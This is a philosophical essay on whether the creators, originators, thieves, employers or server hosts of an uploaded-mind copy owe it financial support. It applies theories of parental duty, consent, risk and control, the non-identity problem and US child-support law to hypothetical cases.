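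Unlike a child, the copy will remember ordering its own creation if the lawyer gives the order before her scan, which complicates the question of who is responsible for it. On the psychological views discussed earlier, the copy is then as closely connected to the woman who gave the order as the lawyer is. The two might therefore share responsibility for the copy's need, as they share the loan from her brother, although only the lawyer has money to meet it. If she instead starts the copy from a month-old scan, it doesn't remember the decision and had no part in it. Even if the copy does remember the decision, that may not amount to agreeing to its terms.

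### Accepting the role

Voluntarists, among them Onora O'Neill and Brake, think that causing somebody's need is not enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People acquire demanding duties to particular others only by voluntarily taking them on.
2. Supporting a child, or a copy, is a demanding duty of this kind.
3. So only someone who has taken on the role of supporter has the duty.

The encyclopedia gives two reasons for the first premise. First, adults normally acquire the duties of a role, such as a doctor's or a guardian's, by accepting the role. Second, parents' duties vary from one society to another, so it seems unfair to impose all of them on someone who never agreed to them. O'Neill also makes acceptance part of the right to have children. On her view, people exercise that right only if they intend to raise the child to have a life at least normal for its society. By the same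 standard, a maker who has no plan for paying the copy's rent would not be exercising a freedom that deserves protection.

The strongest example in favor of voluntarism resembles the stolen scan. Bruce stores sperm before a risky medical treatment, and the sperm bank mistakenly gives it to Bessie, who has a child. Many people feel that Bruce isn't the child's parent in any morally important sense, because he never chose to create the child. The lawyer didn't choose to run her backup either. The 2014 blog post likewise argues that nobody should have to spend resources on a backup they didn't choose to start.

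But Bruce's case is easy partly because Bessie wants the child. The thief may want only free legal work. If he never accepts the role of supporter, voluntarism excuses him as well as his victim, and the copy has a claim on nobody. The law firm could get the same result by writing into its contracts that it accepts no responsibility for its copies. This is a more damaging version of the usual objection that voluntarism excuses men who father children by accident, because those men may have hoped to avoid having a child, while the thief intended to make the copy and doesn't want to support it.

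Timing is also a difficulty. The encyclopedia describes a couple who conceive by accident and plan to give the baby up for adoption, then change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. It is hard to believe that they were no more the baby's parents than anyone else during that time. The gap matters for copies because a copy could be started and deleted in even less time.

Millum's answer is that if convention settles what parents must do, it can also settle which voluntary acts count as accepting the role. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant has agreed to pay for it, whatever he was thinking. A society could likewise decide that running a copy counts as agreeing to support it. Voluntarism would then have nearly the same results as the narrower causal account, and the thief and the firm would both have to provide support. However, this works only once the convention exists, and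 people may make the first copies before it does.

### Imposing burdens and risks

A copy's life will contain burdens that it never agreed to. Joel Feinberg compared having a disabled child to breaking someone's leg while saving his life, since in both cases a harm is necessary for a greater good. Seana Shiffrin objects that the man would otherwise have died, whereas a child who is never conceived suffers nothing. She argues that people should hesitate to harm someone without consent merely to give them a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't save them from anything worse. This applies even if the recipient would later say that the benefit was worth the harm. She concludes that having children is more morally problematic than people usually think.

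Her point suggests an argument for support:

1. Anyone who burdens another person without consent, and not to save them from something worse, should bear the costs.
2. Making a copy burdens it with rent, a search for work and the loss of the home it remembers, and doesn't rescue it from anything.
3. So the maker should bear the costs.

The second premise is easier to accept for a copy than for a baby, because the lawyer's copy wakes up missing her husband, while a newborn doesn't know what it lacks. Critics object that Shiffrin's view may imply that having any child is wrong, since every life contains some harm. But the argument for a duty of support needs only the weaker claim that people who impose burdens should help make up for them. Critics also doubt that being brought into existence can benefit or harm anyone, since the person would otherwise not have existed. This doubt is part of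 the *non-identity problem*, which matters most when a maker claims that the copy has no grounds for complaint.

In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, the philosopher Rivka Weinberg bases parental obligation on risk. Driving exposes other people to danger, so drivers have to learn the rules, stay sober and buy insurance. Parents expose their children to all of life's dangers, so society holds them to a very high standard of care. Her two premises are that people who expose others to serious risks must take care of them or compensate them, and that procreation exposes children to such risks. Making a copy would seem to expose the copy to serious risks too.

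Weinberg considers a doctor who saves an unconscious patient. The patient will face more of life's risks as a result, but the doctor doesn't owe him a parent's care, because he was already alive and presumably wanted to go on living. This gives a reason to treat running a backup differently depending on whether the original person is still alive. Technicians who restore the lawyer's backup after she dies in a fire resemble the doctor, at least if the restored person is the lawyer. If they run the backup while she is alive, they resemble parents, because they create another person who will face life's risks.

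Weinberg also proposes a stricter rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* calls the "Hazmat Theory". People who control hazardous materials are liable for what happens, regardless of their precautions. If a pet lion escapes and mauls a neighbour, the owner is liable however good the cage was. Weinberg counts sperm and eggs as hazardous because their union can produce a child with serious needs. In *The Moral Complexity of Sperm Donation* (2008), she questions the common assumption that a man abandons no responsibility when he sells sperm to an agency and waives his parental rights.

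A stored scan of a mind is at least as hazardous in this sense. *Why Gametes are not Like Enriched Uranium* (2016) notes that, under the theory, people may be able to avoid parental responsibility only by abstaining from sex or having surgery. Scans are easier to avoid, since nobody is born with one and most people could decline to have one made. The article also criticises the theory for failing to distinguish properly between procreative costs and parental responsibility. Even if the criticism is right, a copy that could claim only procreative costs would still get most of what it needs.

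The Hazmat Theory is harsh on the victim of the theft if it makes the lawyer liable regardless of her precautions, since she may then have to support a copy that a criminal made from her medical backup. A standard of care, like the one for drivers, would be more reasonable. She would owe nothing if she had encrypted the file and locked it away, but she might owe something, though much less than the thief, if she had left it on a shared office drive. Read strictly, the theory may not make her liable, because her liability came from her control over the scan, and the thief now has that control.

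### Controlling what the copy needs to live

Control can also create duties after a copy is running:

1. Anyone who controls another person's means of life, and can prevent others from helping, owes that person basic care for as long as the control lasts.
2. Whoever controls a copy's computer is usually in this position.
3. So that person owes the copy basic care until it can leave or run itself.

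Prisons have to feed prisoners for the same reason, even though the guards didn't create them and may not have wanted the job. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a more extreme case, a computer game like The Sims in which the characters are conscious. The player could change their personalities, send disasters, raise the dead and return to an earlier saved version of the world. The player would be a god to the characters, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the player would probably have a god's obligation to ensure that the characters don't suffer needlessly.

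This account covers people whom the causal account misses. Someone who buys the thief's server and finds a frightened lawyer running on it did nothing to create her, but still may not simply switch her off. Schwitzgebel and Garza take a similar view of people who buy and launch an artificial mind or adopt one from a previous caretaker. Under this account, an originator who has no access to the computer has no duty to the copy.

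The weakness of basing the duty on control is that the controller can escape it by giving up control. The thief could move his unwanted copy to a commercial host, pay one week's rent and disappear. The host would then control the power switch, but it would be odd if that gave the host a parent's duties. A landlord doesn't have to house a tenant for free forever. But an evicted tenant can walk out, while a copy can leave only if it has another computer to move to. The host should probably give the copy time to find one and, if it can't, store its file safely. This duty is much smaller than supporting the copy through a year of unemployment.

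### Who would owe support in the four cases

The table applies the four accounts, using the narrower version of the causal account. The entries for the risk account assume a standard of care instead of strict liability.

| | Caused the need | Accepted the role | Imposed the risk | Controls the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | The lawyer | The lawyer, if ordering a copy counts as acceptance | The lawyer | The lawyer, until the copy is independent |
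| Stolen scan | The thief | The thief, if running a copy counts as acceptance; otherwise nobody | The thief, and the lawyer if she was careless | The thief, then anyone who takes over the server |
| Employee | The firm, and perhaps the draftswoman | The firm, on the same condition; the draftswoman only if she agreed to help | The firm and the draftswoman | The firm |
| Second generation | The first copy | The first copy, on the same condition | The first copy, and the lawyer if she could foresee it | The first copy, until the second is independent |

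On every account, the duty to support the copy falls first on its maker, although under voluntarism this depends on a suitable convention. The originator owes support mainly when she was also the maker, agreed to the copying or took careless risks with her scan. Resembling the copy is not enough. The duty that Bostrom and Shulman place on an artificial mind's original developer doesn't change this, because a developer chooses how a mind will work and the lawyer didn't design her own brain. The closest equivalent to a developer in her case is the company that turned her scan into a working emulation.

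The employed draftswoman is the hardest case, because she and the firm both chose freely and the copy would not exist without both choices. She resembles a sperm donor who deals with a clinic. Some philosophers think donors can transfer their responsibilities, especially if somebody screens the people who will raise the child. Others, including Weinberg, reply that parental responsibilities involve personal relationships and can't be transferred. That objection is weaker for an adult copy that mainly needs money. The draftswoman could reasonably leave the payments to a solvent firm that has promised to make them. But if she knew the firm was nearly bankrupt, she would be partly responsible for what then happened to the copy.

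Even if the firm considers itself only the copy's employer, it owes the copy more than wages until the copy can resign and survive. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that employment is usually too weak a model for what creators owe, but that it could fit an artificial mind that can support itself and willingly takes the job. The copy may remember accepting the draftswoman's job, but it has not yet had a chance to turn down the job it is now being given.

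If the first copy makes a second, the first copy is the originator and maker in the lawyer's place. Grandparents don't normally have to support a grandchild if its parents can, and the same seems true of the lawyer. But she knows the first copy's character unusually well. If she has always wanted a large family of copies, she can predict that the first copy will want one too. If she then gives it the means to make fifty more, she is taking a risk with their lives as well as its own. She may also be partly to blame if she left the first copy with nothing and it can't support the second as a result.

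These accounts can be combined. Bayne and Kolers favour a pluralist view, on which more than one kind of relationship can make someone a parent. A copy could then have claims on a firm that caused it to need help, an originator who promised to help and a server owner who controls its power supply. This would protect the copy more than any single account would, but somebody would have to decide how to divide the cost among them.

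### Whether a competent adult needs support

All these arguments assume that the copy needs help. But the lawyer's copy could negotiate her own rent, and she seems to need a parent no more than any other forty-year-old does.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), Schwitzgebel argued that people's moral relation to thinking, feeling robots would be more like that of parents to their children than that of strangers to each other. But he and Garza note that a created mind is less like a child if it is capable of mature judgment from birth. They think the comparison with parents fits best when the mind couldn't survive without its creator's support and the creator helps to shape it as it grows. The lawyer's copy meets at most the first condition, since she shaped it only by living her own life before the scan.

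This difference between a copy and a child affects what a maker may do. A parent can refuse a child ice cream and send it to bed, but the lawyer has no such authority over a copy with the same judgment she has. If she owes the copy money, the copy should decide how to spend it.

However, a competent copy still needs money to get started. If the lawyer lost her house, savings, job and marriage in one night, she would still know contract law, but she would need somewhere to live while she looked for work. The copy starts in roughly that position. IEET's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from a think tank on emerging technologies, applies a list of parental duties to artificial minds, including giving children a good education, seeing that they marry suitably and giving them their inheritance. The copy already has the lawyer's education and remembers her wedding, but it has no inheritance.

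The 2014 blog post reaches a similar compromise. It treats a person called Alice as the parent of her running backup, with a parent's duties. The backup is presumably as capable an adult as Alice, so she may only have to give it somewhere to run and some initial funds, for a period set by law or custom.

Weinberg would probably ask for more. She argues that parents' obligation to their children lasts for the children's whole lives, although it demands less when the children can look after themselves. Grown children may still need help to pay for a kidney transplant or to buy food between jobs. She also questions why children who could manage alone should have to do all the work, since they never asked to exist and their parents created the problem. But she accepts that adult children's own mistakes and parents' legitimate interests limit what parents owe.

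A lifelong duty becomes much more demanding if the life has no natural end. A human parent usually dies before the child does, but an emulation could run for as long as somebody maintained the hardware. If the lawyer were also an emulation, she might still be insuring her copy against unemployment after three centuries. By then, most of its troubles would come from its own choices and the economy, and little of the disadvantage she gave it at the start would remain. The argument from neediness therefore supports helping a copy get established much more strongly than it supports giving it a permanent income. If the firm's copy starts work immediately at a good wage, it may at first need only some security against losing the job.

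### What the copy might owe in return

The lawyer might accept that she has to support her copy but expect repayment later. If she lends it money on terms that it freely accepts once it is running, it owes her the money like any other borrower. But she can't charge it for having created it. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that a child in some sense "owes" its existence to its parents, but deny that this debt entitles them to end the child's life. The copy also doesn't have to repay support it was already owed, just as a pedestrian doesn't have to repay a driver who compensated him for breaking his leg.

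Philosophers have had a similar argument about ageing parents. In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, English (1992) objects to using the word "owe" for every duty, and argues that the metaphor of debt doesn't suit a loving relationship. *Duties to Aging Parents* also rejects repayment for past services, but treats as inadequate English's view that grown children owe only what comes naturally from affection. It starts from the duties of friends, which make sense within an ongoing mutual relationship.

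On either view, the copy's duties to the lawyer would depend on their relationship. If she paid for its first year and they talk every week, it would be callous for the copy to ignore her when she is ill. If a thief made the copy and she has never met it, the copy has no such relationship with her, and it owes the thief no gratitude. It would still have to keep her clients' secrets, which it remembers promising to protect, but it would owe that duty to the clients.

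The lawyer and her copy may also come to resemble twins more than parent and child. They share parents and a childhood, and neither raised the other. The encyclopedia notes that it is hard to see siblings' duties as ones they chose to take on, so the two might owe each other some help in a crisis even if neither had promised any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes grown children deciding how much money, happiness or guest-bedroom space to give up for a parent who needs care. If the lawyer stays biological, her copy could face that decision about her when she is eighty and it can still work as well as it did on its first day.

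## Whether the originator can consent for the copy

A copy's maker can argue that the copy agreed to be made, a defence no parent has, because nobody can ask a child whether it wants to be born. If the lawyer orders a copy in the morning and technicians scan her at noon, the copy will remember giving the order. The maker can argue that the mind that agreed was the copy's own mind that morning, and that people who knowingly accept a hardship can't demand compensation for it. This defence doesn't help the thief, since nobody agreed to let him run the stolen backup. But if it works for the lawyer or the law firm, it undermines most of the arguments for support so far, which assume that somebody put the copy in need without its agreement.

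### The exchange under "On Disowning Descendants"

Two commenters argued about this defence under *On Disowning Descendants*, a post by Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post had appeared by January 2015, when an online reading group quoted it in *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom. Hanson compares people who reject a future full of strange descendants to parents who disown their children, and he advises them to study those descendants' lives in detail first, but he doesn't discuss consent.

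In the Overcoming Bias comments, a defender of free copying pointed out that a person agrees to have his brain scanned. A critic, IMASBA, answered that the copy is a separate entity and that nobody has the right to decide for it. The defender replied that we know pretty well what the copy would want, because the person it was copied from consented just before, and that children never consent to being born. IMASBA objected that the original "consented to being copied, not to become a copy" who has to start again with nothing. The defender said the original had consented to both. He argued that, by IMASBA's logic, someone ought to kill him painlessly in his sleep tonight, because the person he will be tomorrow hasn't agreed to wake up.

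The defender is right that the lawyer knows far more about her copy's wishes than any parent knows about a future child's. But knowing what people want is different from having their permission. A man who has been married for thirty years may know which car his wife would choose, but he still can't sign her name on the loan. The comparison with sleep leaves out the copy's loss of property. A woman who wakes up on Tuesday still has the house and savings she had on Monday. If sleep regularly transferred people's property to someone else, they would also want a say when they woke up.

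People can also withdraw consent, at least to something that goes on for years. Someone who accepts a job on Friday can resign on Monday. So if the lawyer's agreement passes to the copy along with her memories, her power to withdraw it should pass too.

If people may have children without any consent, they may well be allowed to make copies with the partial consent of an earlier self. But parents have to support their children, who never agreed to exist, so the defender's comparison gives no reason to excuse people from paying to support their copies. IMASBA made much the same reply. Society forces parents to look after their children or hand them to someone who will, and IMASBA had no objection to copying as long as the creator, or a welfare programme, helped the copy establish itself.

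IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* offers a simpler version of the defence. It treats a "mindclone" and its biological original as one person, so the original's request is enough consent, just as a person can authorise one or many plastic surgeries on her own face. This works only if the lawyer and her copy are the same person while both are alive, which most of the theories of identity discussed earlier reject. A surgery patient also lives with the results of her decision herself, whereas the lawyer would be deciding for a copy that has to live with them.

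The same essay proposes that a guardian or an ethics committee should consent for minds that are not extensions of anyone, as parents do when a newborn needs experimental treatment. Whoever consents must have the patient's best interests in mind and not care mainly about whether the experiment succeeds. If the copy is another person, the lawyer is at most its guardian, and she fails this condition if she stands to profit from its work.

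### The lawyer on the island

In IMASBA's main example, the original could be relaxing on a luxurious island after choosing for his copy to become an enslaved drone, a life he would never choose for himself.

Suppose a firm pays the lawyer $300,000 for the right to run one copy of her for five years. The copy reviews documents for eighty hours a week in return for its computer time. When a worker signs an ordinary employment contract, her signature is some evidence that the job is worth having, because she gets both the work and the wage. The lawyer gets the money but does none of the work, so her signature shows only that she would accept $300,000 to have someone else do the drudgery.

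The defender answered that people are equally free to ruin their health and waste their money, leaving their future selves to suffer. Some philosophers would deny that people are morally free to do so, as Schofield does in the case of the young smoker. Even if they are, spendthrifts usually hold back because they expect to go hungry themselves. A lawyer who regards the copy as a stranger doesn't have that reason to hold back. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* expects that makers will always find people who consent to copying with minimal or no assurances for the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies, and the commenter thinks you could probably find many today.

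The deal would look much better if the firm paid the $300,000 into an account that only the copy could use, but then a selfish lawyer would have no reason to sign.

### Not knowing which one she will be

The lawyer might be less careless if she didn't know whether she would wake up on the island or at the desk. Both women will remember lying down in the scanner, so beforehand she might give herself an even chance of being either. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose fair rules for a society because they don't know what position they will have in it.

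Her present life might count as 0, life on the island as +100 and life at the desk as −60. The average of island and desk is then +20, so she would agree if she cared only about averages. If the desk were as bad as −150, the average would be −25 and she would refuse. The number of copies also matters, since with one woman on the island and nine at desks, and an equal chance of being each of them, the average falls to −44. Uncertainty would therefore lead her to refuse some of the worst offers. But she could still accept almost any life at the desk if life on the island were good enough, since raising the island to +200 makes even the −150 desk acceptable. Rawls thought that people behind the veil should look to the worst position rather than the average, and by that rule she would refuse all these offers.

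It's also doubtful that she is uncertain about anything before the scan, as she would be before a coin toss. She may already know everything that will happen, which is that one woman will wake up on the island and another at the desk. If she holds a biological view of survival, she will confidently expect to be the one on the island, and then the even odds give the copy no protection.

A different procedure could make the uncertainty real. If the lawyer were already an emulation, technicians could start two instances of her in identical rooms, ask each whether to go ahead, and only then draw lots to decide who gets the island and who gets the desk. Each would be gambling with her own future, and the one who lost would have agreed both before and after the copying. I would call that consent much fairer, provided either could refuse and still have somewhere to live. If the technicians would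 delete them both for refusing, their agreement would do little to justify the procedure.

### Whether the copy has itself to blame

Someone might say that the copy brought its troubles on itself, because it remembers choosing. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 18* suggests letting each group of copies run its own affairs, even as a dictatorship. The commenter argues that this could be fair because the copies chose before the split to dominate other copies, and anyone enslaved by his own copy must be the sort of person who seizes control when he can. According to a follow-up comment, complaining of oppression by an almost identical clone is "all but an admission" that you would oppress others too.

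The desk copy can still have a valid complaint against the lawyer, even if it would sound hypocritical complaining about a bargain it remembers thinking clever. A burglar can likewise call the police when someone burgles his house. And the copy's hypocrisy is no defense for the firm, which never shared the lawyer's mind and is profiting from the copy's work.

The woman on the island shares responsibility for the decision. That doesn't justify giving her all the money and the copy all the work, and it would be a better reason to split both. If the firm paid $300,000 and the copy needs $20,000 to get established, the two of them could set aside the $20,000, take $140,000 each, and divide the document review.

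The lawyer may also have decided badly because she had never been a copy. She could read the contract and still not imagine remembering a husband who is now on an island with someone else. People usually have to live with some of their mistakes because others would otherwise bear the consequences, but the lawyer has already left the copy to bear most of the consequences of hers.

### Terms agreed in advance

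Even a fair lottery or a well-informed decision might not be enough if the copy loses its freedom, because many people think nobody can consent to slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who sells himself as a slave gives up his liberty for good, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide for himself. Robert Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

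Even Nozick's answer doesn't cover the island case, because he was discussing people who sell themselves, and the lawyer stays free after she signs the contract. Unless she and the copy are the same person, she is doing something closer to selling someone else.

DataPacRat's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction written as a user guide from 2040, describes a less harsh advance agreement. LoadBear died in 2028 and had his brain frozen, and a society scanned it in 2037 in line with his recorded wishes. His running copies want to avoid extinction, so they let anyone download his original file and run it under a set of terms called the Instrument. Each new copy starts out owing its user for the cost of running it, which the guide calls "instantiation-debt". The user has to keep this debt reasonable and give each copy either a fair chance of paying it off or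 its freedom. The terms also forbid torture and require the user to allow uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada.

The guide gives realistic reasons for either side to comply. A user can slow LoadBear down or delete him, so he has a reason to work. He won't cooperate if he can't reach the outside world, and if a user breaks the terms, he will consider himself free and look for another server. He also has a long-term reason to protect his reputation, since people will run more copies of him if he keeps his word.

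But the new LoadBear never agreed to any of this. His memories stop at his death, years before the copies who accepted the terms woke up. He learns from a start-up script that he is an emulation and that the Instrument is in effect. He resembles the English emigrants who paid for their passage to America with years of labour, except that they agreed to the terms before they sailed and he learns of them after he wakes. The Instrument voids any agreement LoadBear makes while drunk, on the grounds that valid consent requires a competent mind, so it's hard to see why he should be bound by terms that others accepted while he was dead.

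The lawyer could do better by recording terms shortly before her scan, so that her copy would at least remember them. In contract law, an agreement between two people can often give a third person a benefit but generally can't put him in debt. The same distinction makes sense for copies. If she gets the firm to promise her copy a month's notice and a way to contact her, the copy can hold the firm to that, but it should be able to refuse if she promises that it will work off $50,000.

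A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* saw a difficulty with this. Someone about to copy himself might arrange for one of the two to benefit and the other to suffer abuse, but if the second can appeal to a law against abuse, such arrangements become practically impossible. Preventing them seems like a good reason to allow the appeal. People could still make milder unequal arrangements, such as leaving the house to one copy and a smaller sum to the other.

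### Whether a copy can complain about the terms of its existence

If consent fails as a defence, the maker can argue instead that these terms haven't made the copy worse off, because its life is hard but just about worth living, and it wouldn't exist without them. This is an instance of the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Her actual child has a life worth living, so it's difficult to say how her decision wronged that child, although most people think she had a reason to wait.

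Gregory Kavka took the problem further in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). He imagines a couple in a society where slavery is legal. They don't plan to have children, but a slaveholder offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want a yacht. Suppose the child's life, though restricted, is still better than no life. The parents could then tell the child that they haven't harmed it, because it would never have been born if they had refused the money. Kavka thinks they plainly acted wrongly. He suggests extending Kant's rule against using people merely as a means so that it also forbids creating people merely as a means.

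The lawyer on the island is much like this couple, but her copy has a complaint that the child of Parfit's fourteen-year-old doesn't. A different child would be born if the girl waited, whereas the lawyer could run the same scan, put $20,000 in an account for the copy, and still get the same copy. The copy can therefore compare its actual life with a better one it could have had itself. Once it is running, withholding the money makes it worse off in the ordinary sense.

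The maker's best reply is that he would never have run the copy if he had to support it. Suppose a firm expects to make $5,000 from each copy, and support would cost $20,000. The firm would make no copies if the law required support, so a copy can't claim that the lack of such a law left it worse off overall. It can still claim that the firm owes it support now that it exists. Similarly, the slave child can demand its freedom even though its parents would not have conceived a free child, and the builder of Schwitzgebel and Garza's robot must keep maintaining it even if he would never have built it on those terms.

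These claims would fail if an act wronged people only when it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Few people are willing to accept that principle, since it would also excuse the slave child's parents. The copy could also complain that nobody should have made it at all, but this complaint is weaker, because a copy that is glad to be alive may not want to raise it. And a rule requiring support would prevent some lives that the people living them would have valued.

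The non-identity defence is also hard to combine with the consent defence. If the copy is the lawyer, it existed before the scan and can complain that copying made it worse off by moving it from a comfortable house to a rented server. If the copy is someone new, it never consented. A follower of Parfit might try to keep both defences by saying that the copy is a new person who inherits the lawyer's consent through their close psychological connection. This position is coherent, but the copy would then also inherit her claim to the house.

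### Why agreement may be a poor safeguard

A cautious maker could wait and ask the copy itself. Bostrom and Shulman think an artificial mind capable of informed consent should not do any work without giving that consent. But they don't think consent reliably protects such minds, even those as intelligent as a human adult.

One of their reasons is that makers can engineer consent. The firm could edit the copy until it loves document review. Editing might not be necessary, though. Bostrom and Shulman point out that somebody with exact copies of a mind could experiment on some of them to find psychological weaknesses, then exploit those weaknesses in the others. The firm could offer the same bad contract to a thousand instances of the lawyer in a thousand different wordings, and use the one that works. Each instance would have a normal adult's ability to refuse, but would face a sales pitch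 the firm had tested on copies of the same mind.

Their other reason is that copying one willing person could make everyone else's refusal useless. Suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 lawyers refuse to let anyone copy them for subsistence pay and one agrees. In today's labour market, the one who agrees can fill only one job, and employers have to offer everyone else something better. If firms can copy her, they can fill every job with her. Bostrom and Shulman warn of an "enormous exploited underclass" descended from one unusually compliant person. LoadBear shows how this could start. He offers himself at minimal cost compared with the alternatives, and the guide recommends him for isolated projects that would drive more sociable emulations insane.

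Poverty can make the problem worse. In *Superintelligence 18*, the commenter who predicted consenting egoists adds that emulations on low wages would also accept extensive changes to their minds if the alternative were starvation. A promise that they won't be left in abject pain would probably be enough to get their agreement. A copy that had accepted poverty would then be too poor to refuse the changes.

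Bostrom and Shulman propose that if a mind can evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created. This standard doesn't rely on the originator's signed consent. They add that people should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even ones that would approve. Without the second rule, a firm could meet the first by producing miserable workers who are grateful to have been created.

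The lawyer could fairly easily judge an unedited copy by this standard, by asking herself whether she would be glad to wake up in its position. A heavily edited copy is harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of a digital mind could observe the effects of changes to it and then approve or veto them. An unedited version of the lawyer could, for example, spend a week with her edited copy before deciding whether the firm may make more. The firm would have to pay for her time, but she would know what she was agreeing to.

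A copy may approve of having been created and still object to the terms of its creation. Many people are glad to have been born but think their father should have paid child support. So whether a copy would approve helps to decide whether anyone should make it, but its approval doesn't release the maker from supporting it.

### The option of a painless death

The defender in the Overcoming Bias comments also assumed that emulations would own themselves and could shut themselves down painlessly at any time, perhaps with a legal right to do so. A copy that hated its life could look for another job or for charity, and if it found neither, it could shut itself down. He saw no good reason why never existing would be better than existing and then dying painlessly, so on his view copying can't do much harm.

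IMASBA answered that being killed is not the same as never having lived. A person who never exists has no plans to lose. The lawyer's copy starts with forty years of attachments and a strong wish to go on living, and would have to overcome both to use the exit. IMASBA also thought it made no practical difference whether quitting a job led to a firing squad or to starving in the gutter. If a copy keeps working because the only alternative is death, its choice shows that it prefers the work to dying. That isn't evidence that the terms are fair, any more than it would be if someone handed their wallet to an armed robber.

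The defender made a possible exception for children who will suffer, because for some years they can't make such choices for themselves. Grown children can, but a father who abandoned his adult daughter on a raft in the middle of the ocean and left her a painless pill would not have done his duty by her. It's unclear why a maker who strands a competent copy would have done any better.

The exit also works only if the copy controls it. Whoever holds the file can rerun it from a moment before the copy decided to stop, as often as necessary, until one instance keeps working. Even so, a secure right to stop would be worth having, because a copy that somebody is tormenting on a hidden server may have no other escape. For a copy that is merely poor, pausing is a gentler alternative. If a user no longer wants to run a LoadBear, the guide recommends pausing him, storing his file and charging no interest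 in the meantime. The copy then doesn't have to die to escape debt, but he will still need an income when somebody starts him again.

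## What support would consist of, and how far child support is a guide

Writers who think a copy should get something rarely say how much. The blog post *neuroethics in the era of advanced consciousness technologies* comes closest, calling for somewhere to run and initial funds for a set period, but it doesn't specify the amount or the length of the period. It adds that Alice, the person copied, would still have this duty if amnesia or a degenerative brain disease later made her unlike her copy. IMASBA, the critic on Hanson's blog who wanted creators to help their copies get established, gave no figure either.

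Other proposals treat the copy as a co-owner. A participant in a 1997 online discussion, quoted in Michael Lorrey's message *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, wanted to divide the original person's resources equally with the clone, because each had done as much as the other to earn them. Anders Sandberg's *Copy Rights* (2001), an entry in the encyclopedia of an invented future world, lists several legal arrangements. A person and her copy might have equal rights to her property, or form a kind of corporation that they could split up if they parted ways. Property might also belong to the whole group of copies, which would then answer for a bank robbery by any of them. Some jurisdictions might protect copies from deletion but not let them own anything.

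A copy that nobody may delete and that can't own anything could never save, so somebody would have to pay its rent forever. With the corporation, if the lawyer makes three copies and each has an equal say, the copies can outvote her and sell the house.

Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who calls such copies mindclones, holds that a person and her mindclone remain one identity even if they decide to live apart. She compares the arrangement to a joint bank account, a prospect that doesn't stop most people from marrying. But couples who separate usually close their joint account, because either of them could empty it. The lawyer's copy could empty her accounts as soon as it existed, because it would know all her passwords.

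Whether a copy would be better off treated as a child or as a co-owner depends on the originator's finances. If the lawyer has $1,000 in the bank and earns $10,000 a month, a co-owner would get $500, while a child could receive support from her salary for years. If she has retired with $400,000, half her property would probably be worth more to the copy than any support payments.

### Who pays, and who is excused

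Child support is the obvious precedent for drawing on her salary. According to *The Theory of Child Support* (Ellman and Ellman, 2008), more Americans pay or receive money under child support orders than under any other kind of civil judgment. The law assumes that the public should support a child only if its parents can't.

People who never meant to become parents can owe child support. Ellman and Ellman cite American cases from the 1990s in which courts ordered a boy to support a child conceived when an adult woman committed statutory rape against him. Yet a man who deliberately provides sperm for artificial insemination may owe nothing. If judges applied these rules literally to copying, the lawyer whose backup was stolen might have to support the copy the thief made, while the draftswoman who supplied her scan to the firm might owe her copy nothing. The first result is nearly the opposite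 of what the arguments about causing need and accepting a role supported, because those arguments would make the thief pay.

The law is so hard on the boy because a child has only two parents to turn to, and if one is excused, the other or the taxpayer has to make up the difference. A copy may be able to turn to a thief, a firm and a hosting company as well as the person copied. The treatment of sperm donors is easier to apply to copies. It works tolerably well because somebody else usually wants the child and takes the donor's place, as a solvent firm could take the draftswoman's.

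Adoption also allows parents to pass on their duties. Brinig, a law professor, explains in *Parent and Child* (1997) that birth mothers can almost never give binding consent to an adoption before the birth, because of the attachment that forms at and shortly after it. A lawyer who promises her copy to a charity before the scan may also feel differently once the copy exists and contacts her. More importantly, an adult copy, unlike a newborn, can decide for itself, so it isn't hers to give away. She can pass on only her duty to pay. People who are owed money can normally refuse to let a less reliable debtor replace a sound one, and the copy should be able to do the same.

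American states also forbid the sale of babies, and most ban adoption payments that aren't directly connected to the child's well-being. The same rule would be useful for copies. It would let the lawyer pay a charity $20,000 to take over her copy's support, but it would stop the firm from paying her $20,000 for the copy, because that would be a sale. Whoever takes over the support also needs to know about any defects in the emulation. Brinig reports that by mid-1995 adoptive parents had won five of ten reported lawsuits against agencies, and that in all five the agency had deliberately misinformed them about the child's health.

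Poverty can also excuse a parent from paying support. Many American states have a *self-support reserve*, an amount of income that a parent may keep before paying anything. Arizona's 2004 guidelines let a court reduce support to zero if the paying parent earned less than $775 a month. Ellman and Ellman comment that moving money between desperately poor households does little good. Moving it from a poor emulation to its even poorer copy would do little good either. But a poor emulation with access to hardware could make a hundred copies in an afternoon, far more than the number of children a parent could have, and owe none of them anything. Extending this excuse, which is humane for parents, to emulations would therefore require either a limit on copying or someone else to pay the support.

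### How much

Ellman and Ellman point out that nobody can work out what a child costs without first choosing a standard of living for the child, since feeding a child steak costs more than feeding it noodles. For a copy, part of the choice would be how fast it runs. At half the lawyer's speed, it would need roughly half as much computing, but it would experience only six months for each of her years, and employers who needed work done quickly would hire someone else.

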